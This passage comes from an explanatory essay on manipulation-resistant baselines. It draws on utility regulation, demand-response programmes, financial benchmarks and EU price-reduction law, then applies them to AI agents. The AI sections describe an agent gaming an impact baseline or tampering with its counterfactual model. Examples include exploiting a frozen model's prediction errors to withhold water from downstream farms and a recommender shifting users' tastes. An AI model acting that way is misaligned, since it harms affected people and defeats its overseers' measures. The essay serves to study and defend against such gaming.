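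Dutch regulation of electricity networks sets targets from average industry costs, an approach Pollitt considers close to Shleifer's original scheme. *Incentive regulation and distribution network performance*, a study of the Dutch networks from 2000 to 2024, estimates that regulation produced efficiency gains of 4.0 billion euros, or 451 euros per connection. That figure depends on an estimate of what costs would otherwise have been. Productivity rose by 2.6 percent a year until about 2016, then fell by 4.1 percent a year as the networks invested in the energy transition. The study concludes that yardsticks work well in stable conditions but less well during rapid expansion. One likely reason is that a network with many new wind farms to connect looks inefficient beside one with few. *Regulatory developments*, by the Dutch network operator Alliander, describes a change from 2027 to cost-plus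 regulation, which will again base each company's revenue on its own costs.

Firms can also influence how a regulator measures them. *Strategic Behaviour under Regulation Benchmarking* (Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt, 2003) applied selected gaming tactics to data on American utilities and found that they could significantly affect measured performance and profits. Pollitt expects any single method to become less effective over time and recommends cross-checking several.

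Shleifer compared the scheme to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, which pays hospitals a set amount for each patient based on the diagnosis. A single hospital has little effect on these rates, but it can record a more expensive diagnosis to get a more generous baseline.

### Reports backed by penalties

Customers can often predict their own electricity use better than any formula can. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* shows how a utility can get them to report their plans honestly. Before an event, each customer reports how much it intends to use. The utility then picks some customers at random and pays them for every kWh they use below the amount they reported. Customers who are not picked pay a penalty for every kWh they use below that amount.

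To see why honesty can pay, take a retail price of 0.20, a rebate of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.20 or more. A customer who overstates its plans by one kWh gains 0.60 if the utility picks it. Otherwise the customer either pays the penalty or burns a useless kWh to avoid it, which costs 0.20. If α is the chance of being picked, overstating does not pay when

0.60 × α ≤ 0.20 × (1 − α), or α ≤ 0.25

In general, α cannot exceed the retail price divided by the sum of the rebate and the retail price. Raising the penalty above the retail price does not relax this limit, because the customer can always run the garage heater instead of paying. The rebate must also be large enough to persuade every customer to cut back when picked. Understating never helps, since it only reduces the rebate.

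The drawback is that the utility has to enrol many more customers than it needs for any one event, about four times as many when α is 0.25. In an example from *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program*, α is 0.1, so the operator recruits 200 customers to use 20.

The proof also assumes that customers know exactly what they will use. A family that unexpectedly goes out for the evening would pay a penalty. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program* allows for uncertain consumption and adds a margin within which small errors carry no penalty, so that joining remains worthwhile. Customers can then still inflate their baselines, but only to a limited extent. The paper acknowledges that people may tire of reporting or may not know their normal use, and expects software to do the reporting eventually. The support for both schemes comes from mathematical analysis rather than trials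 with customers.

Uncertainty about events can also protect an ordinary average. *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines* (Ellman and Xiao, 2019) models a New York programme that pays $3 per kWh and expects three events in a season of about 150 days. Under a plain five-day average, an extra kWh on an ordinary day is worth about 6 cents by the paper's formula, so wasting electricity bought at 20 cents per kWh loses money. A customer with a battery still gains, because shifting a kWh into the measured hours costs only 2 cents. If the weather forecast implies a 50% chance of an event on each of the next two days, the extra kWh is worth about 60 cents, and even wasting electricity on the garage heater becomes profitable.

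In *Incentivizing Demand Response Using Auctions*, Chen and Zhu (2024) found a similar pattern among 39 steel producers in Taiwan. Firms bid each day to sell reductions in electricity use, and each firm's baseline was its average use on the last five workdays when it had not won. Winning led firms to cut their use by 12 to 17 percent, but the programme overestimated the reduction by at least half. Firms had bid low on days when they expected to use little power anyway, for example because of maintenance.

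Chen and Zhu found no evidence that firms used extra power to inflate their baselines. They suggest that this was too risky, because a firm could not be sure of winning or know which hours the power company would choose. In addition, the staff who placed the bids did not run the furnaces. Unpredictable events seem to have discouraged firms from moving the baseline, but not from choosing days when it was already too high. Self-reporting would in theory prevent this, since a firm planning maintenance would have to report low use or risk the penalty.

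### Making a baseline expensive to move

Financial contracts often depend on a *benchmark*, such as an average interest rate. For decades the best known was LIBOR, an average of the rates at which large banks said they could borrow. Banks whose profits depended on LIBOR could skew their answers at almost no cost. In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) ask how an administrator should calculate a benchmark from the trades or reports of people who may want to distort it.

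One answer is to weight each trade by its size. Suppose a trader makes trades of total size s in a market with total volume V, and holds contracts that pay R for each unit by which the benchmark rises. Distorting the price of those trades by one unit costs s and moves the benchmark by s/V. The manipulation pays if

R × s/V > s, or R > V

The size of the trader's own trades cancels out, so only the stake and the total volume matter. This calculation leaves out fines and other traders' reactions.

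A benchmark that weighted all trades equally would be much easier to exploit than one that weights them by size. If 100 traders each make one trade of the same size, each has a weight of 1 percent. With equal weights, a trader who splits one trade into 100 small ones then accounts for 100 of 199 trades, or about half the benchmark. With weights based on size, that trader's weight stays at 1 percent. Duffie and Dworczak prove that if an administrator cannot detect or deter splitting, the volume-weighted average price is the best of the unbiased linear benchmarks they consider.

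A benchmark based on actual transactions needs a busy market. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars relied on LIBOR, but banks were making few of the loans it was meant to measure. Its main American replacement is based on a far larger volume of actual overnight loans. Because government bonds secure these loans, the new rate doesn't reflect the risk that a bank will fail, which some lenders wanted a benchmark to include.

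The choice of statistic can also make a baseline harder to manipulate. A shop that sells a coat for 50 euros could charge 80 for one day, return to 50 and advertise a discount of 37 percent. Since May 2022, European Union law has required shops that announce a price reduction to show the lowest price they charged in at least the previous 30 days. The reference price is then 50, so there is no discount to advertise. To raise the reference price, the shop has to charge more for the whole period and lose customers throughout. The electricity formula that averages a customer's highest days is easier to manipulate because a few unusual days are enough to raise it.

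The rule also restricts honest sellers. A shop that briefly sold the coat for 40 euros last week cannot now present 45 as a reduction from 50. National governments may make exceptions, such as for food that spoils quickly. A shop can also avoid the rule by using a different comparison, such as the manufacturer's recommended price, although other consumer law still forbids misleading comparisons.

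A German case shows one way of complying in form only. The supermarket chain Aldi Süd advertised bananas at 1.29 euros as 23 percent off, calculated from its most recent price of 1.69, and gave the lowest price of the past 30 days, also 1.29, in smaller print. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the percentage must be calculated from that lowest price, which makes this discount zero. The case doesn't show how many shops follow the rule.

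### A frozen model of what would have happened

The designer of an AI agent can rarely use a second world as a control group, so the baseline has to come from a model that predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing. Naiff and Goel explicitly assume that the agent does not tamper with this model. One way to support that assumption is to train the model before deployment, store it where the agent cannot write to it, and never update it with data that the agent has influenced.

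Freezing the model fixes its calculations but not the inputs the designer gives it. A stepwise inaction baseline starts each prediction from a state that the agent helped to produce, so the agent that sets a lorry rolling towards a bend can still lower its later penalties, even if the model is perfect and the agent can't alter it. An inaction baseline that starts from the world before deployment prevents this, but it brings back the incentive to undo useful work.

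Like an old meter record, a frozen model becomes outdated. Suppose it predicts that a reservoir would hold 100 units without the agent. After heavy rain the true figure would be 120, so the agent can take 20 units without a penalty. In a drought the true figure would be 80, and the agent can avoid a penalty by withholding 20 units from the farms downstream. Like the steel producers, the agent can exploit the baseline without altering it, as long as it knows when the baseline is wrong.

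The model also needs a definition of doing nothing. Naiff and Goel suggest an action such as outputting an empty string, which is easy to specify for a program that answers questions but a poor default for one that is steering a car. Carroll and colleagues provide some experimental support for freezing. The user model they built in advance ranked their recommenders correctly, though it was least accurate for the one that changed users most.

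### No reward through a protected variable

Farquhar and colleagues leave the protected variable open to influence but remove the agent's reason to use it. Their *path-specific objective* starts from a causal diagram. For a recommender system, the diagram could have three boxes for recommendations, tastes and clicks. One arrow runs directly from recommendations to clicks, because people click on what they like. Two more run from recommendations to tastes and from tastes to clicks. The recommender can therefore get clicks directly or by changing what people want.

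Ordinary training rewards clicks from both paths. A path-specific objective counts only the direct one:

score = expected clicks with the actual recommendations, but with the tastes that users would have had under a default policy

The default could be random recommendations. In the invented figures below, extreme items appeal to few people at first but make users more predictable.

| Items shown | Clicks with default tastes | Clicks with the tastes these items produce |
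|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Extreme | 4 | 9 |

Under ordinary training, balanced items score 5 and extreme items score 9, so the agent favours extreme items. The path-specific objective reduces the score for extreme items to 4, so the agent favours balanced ones. Changing users' tastes no longer affects the score, so the agent has no incentive to do it.

The same method works for a baseline. In the household's diagram, wasted electricity affects the rebate only through the ten-day average. If the utility could calculate the rebate using the average the household would have had without the scheme, wasting electricity would earn nothing, while saving on event days would still earn a rebate. A path-specific objective never counts a gain from moving the baseline, whereas potential-based shaping counts the gain and cancels it with a later penalty.

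This guarantee depends on a correct diagram. For example, extreme items might also influence a user's friends, who then send the user links to similar items. If the designer leaves the friends out of the diagram, the recommender can still get clicks by influencing them. The designer also needs a safe default policy and a reliable estimate of the user's tastes under that policy, and the recommender must not be able to edit that estimate.

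The agent could also still change users' tastes by accident. If extreme items earned 6 clicks with default tastes, the agent would show them to get those clicks and change users' tastes anyway. The argument for path-specific objectives is mainly a formal one about an agent's incentives.

### Limits that need no baseline

A regulator can avoid baselines altogether by setting a fixed limit. If a plant may discharge 5 percent more each year than the year before, its pollution can grow indefinitely. A limit of 100 tonnes prevents this because it doesn't depend on the plant's past record, a counterfactual or a rival's performance. Charging high prices for electricity at peak times also requires no baseline.

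The regulator then has to measure total harm and decide how much to allow. This is practical for tonnes of a chemical at the end of a pipe, but much harder for the risk that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe, which is why Williams and colleagues found comparisons useful. Measuring the total also doesn't show who caused it. For example, a limit measured in the river would also count pollution from plants upstream.

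A plant under an absolute limit can still misreport its discharge or move production to a site the limit does not cover. It also has no reason to discharge less than the limit allows, and may treat the limit as a target, as the carbon-credit plants that ran at their caps did. The regulator can also reintroduce a baseline when it sets the limit. If next year's permits depend on this year's emissions, the plant has a reason to emit more now.

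### Comparison of the designs

| Type of baseline | Routes it closes | Routes it leaves open | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed historical record | Inflating the record after it closes; drift | Inflating it beforehand, if participants know the dates | Goes stale | Field trial; plant and market records |
| Other firms' costs | Inflating one's own record, if the formula excludes it | Altering the comparator through collusion; drift if all costs rise together | Treats different firms as alike | Proof; laboratory experiments; Dutch network data |
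| Randomised control group | Inflating the record; drift | Altering the comparator, through matching or influence on neighbours | Measures groups, not individuals | Field trial |
| Self-report with penalties | Inflating the report, if calls are rare and random | Inflating it when customers can predict calls | Many more customers to recruit | Proofs |
| Volume-weighted transactions | Inflating the record by splitting trades | Altering the benchmark when a stake exceeds market volume | Needs a busy market | Proof |
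| Lowest price in 30 days | Brief inflation of the record | Longer inflation; choosing another comparator | Restricts honest sellers after a short sale | Legal text; one court case |
| Frozen model, run from before deployment | Changing the counterfactual by editing the model; drift | None directly, but the agent can exploit prediction errors | Goes stale; needs a safe "do nothing" | Simulation; formal argument |
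| Path-specific objective | Removes the incentive for all four, if the baseline is protected and the diagram is correct | Accidental changes; paths missing from the diagram | Needs a causal model and a default policy | Proof |
| Absolute limit | All four | None, unless past behaviour sets the limit | Requires measuring total harm | Reasoning; experience with caps and peak prices |
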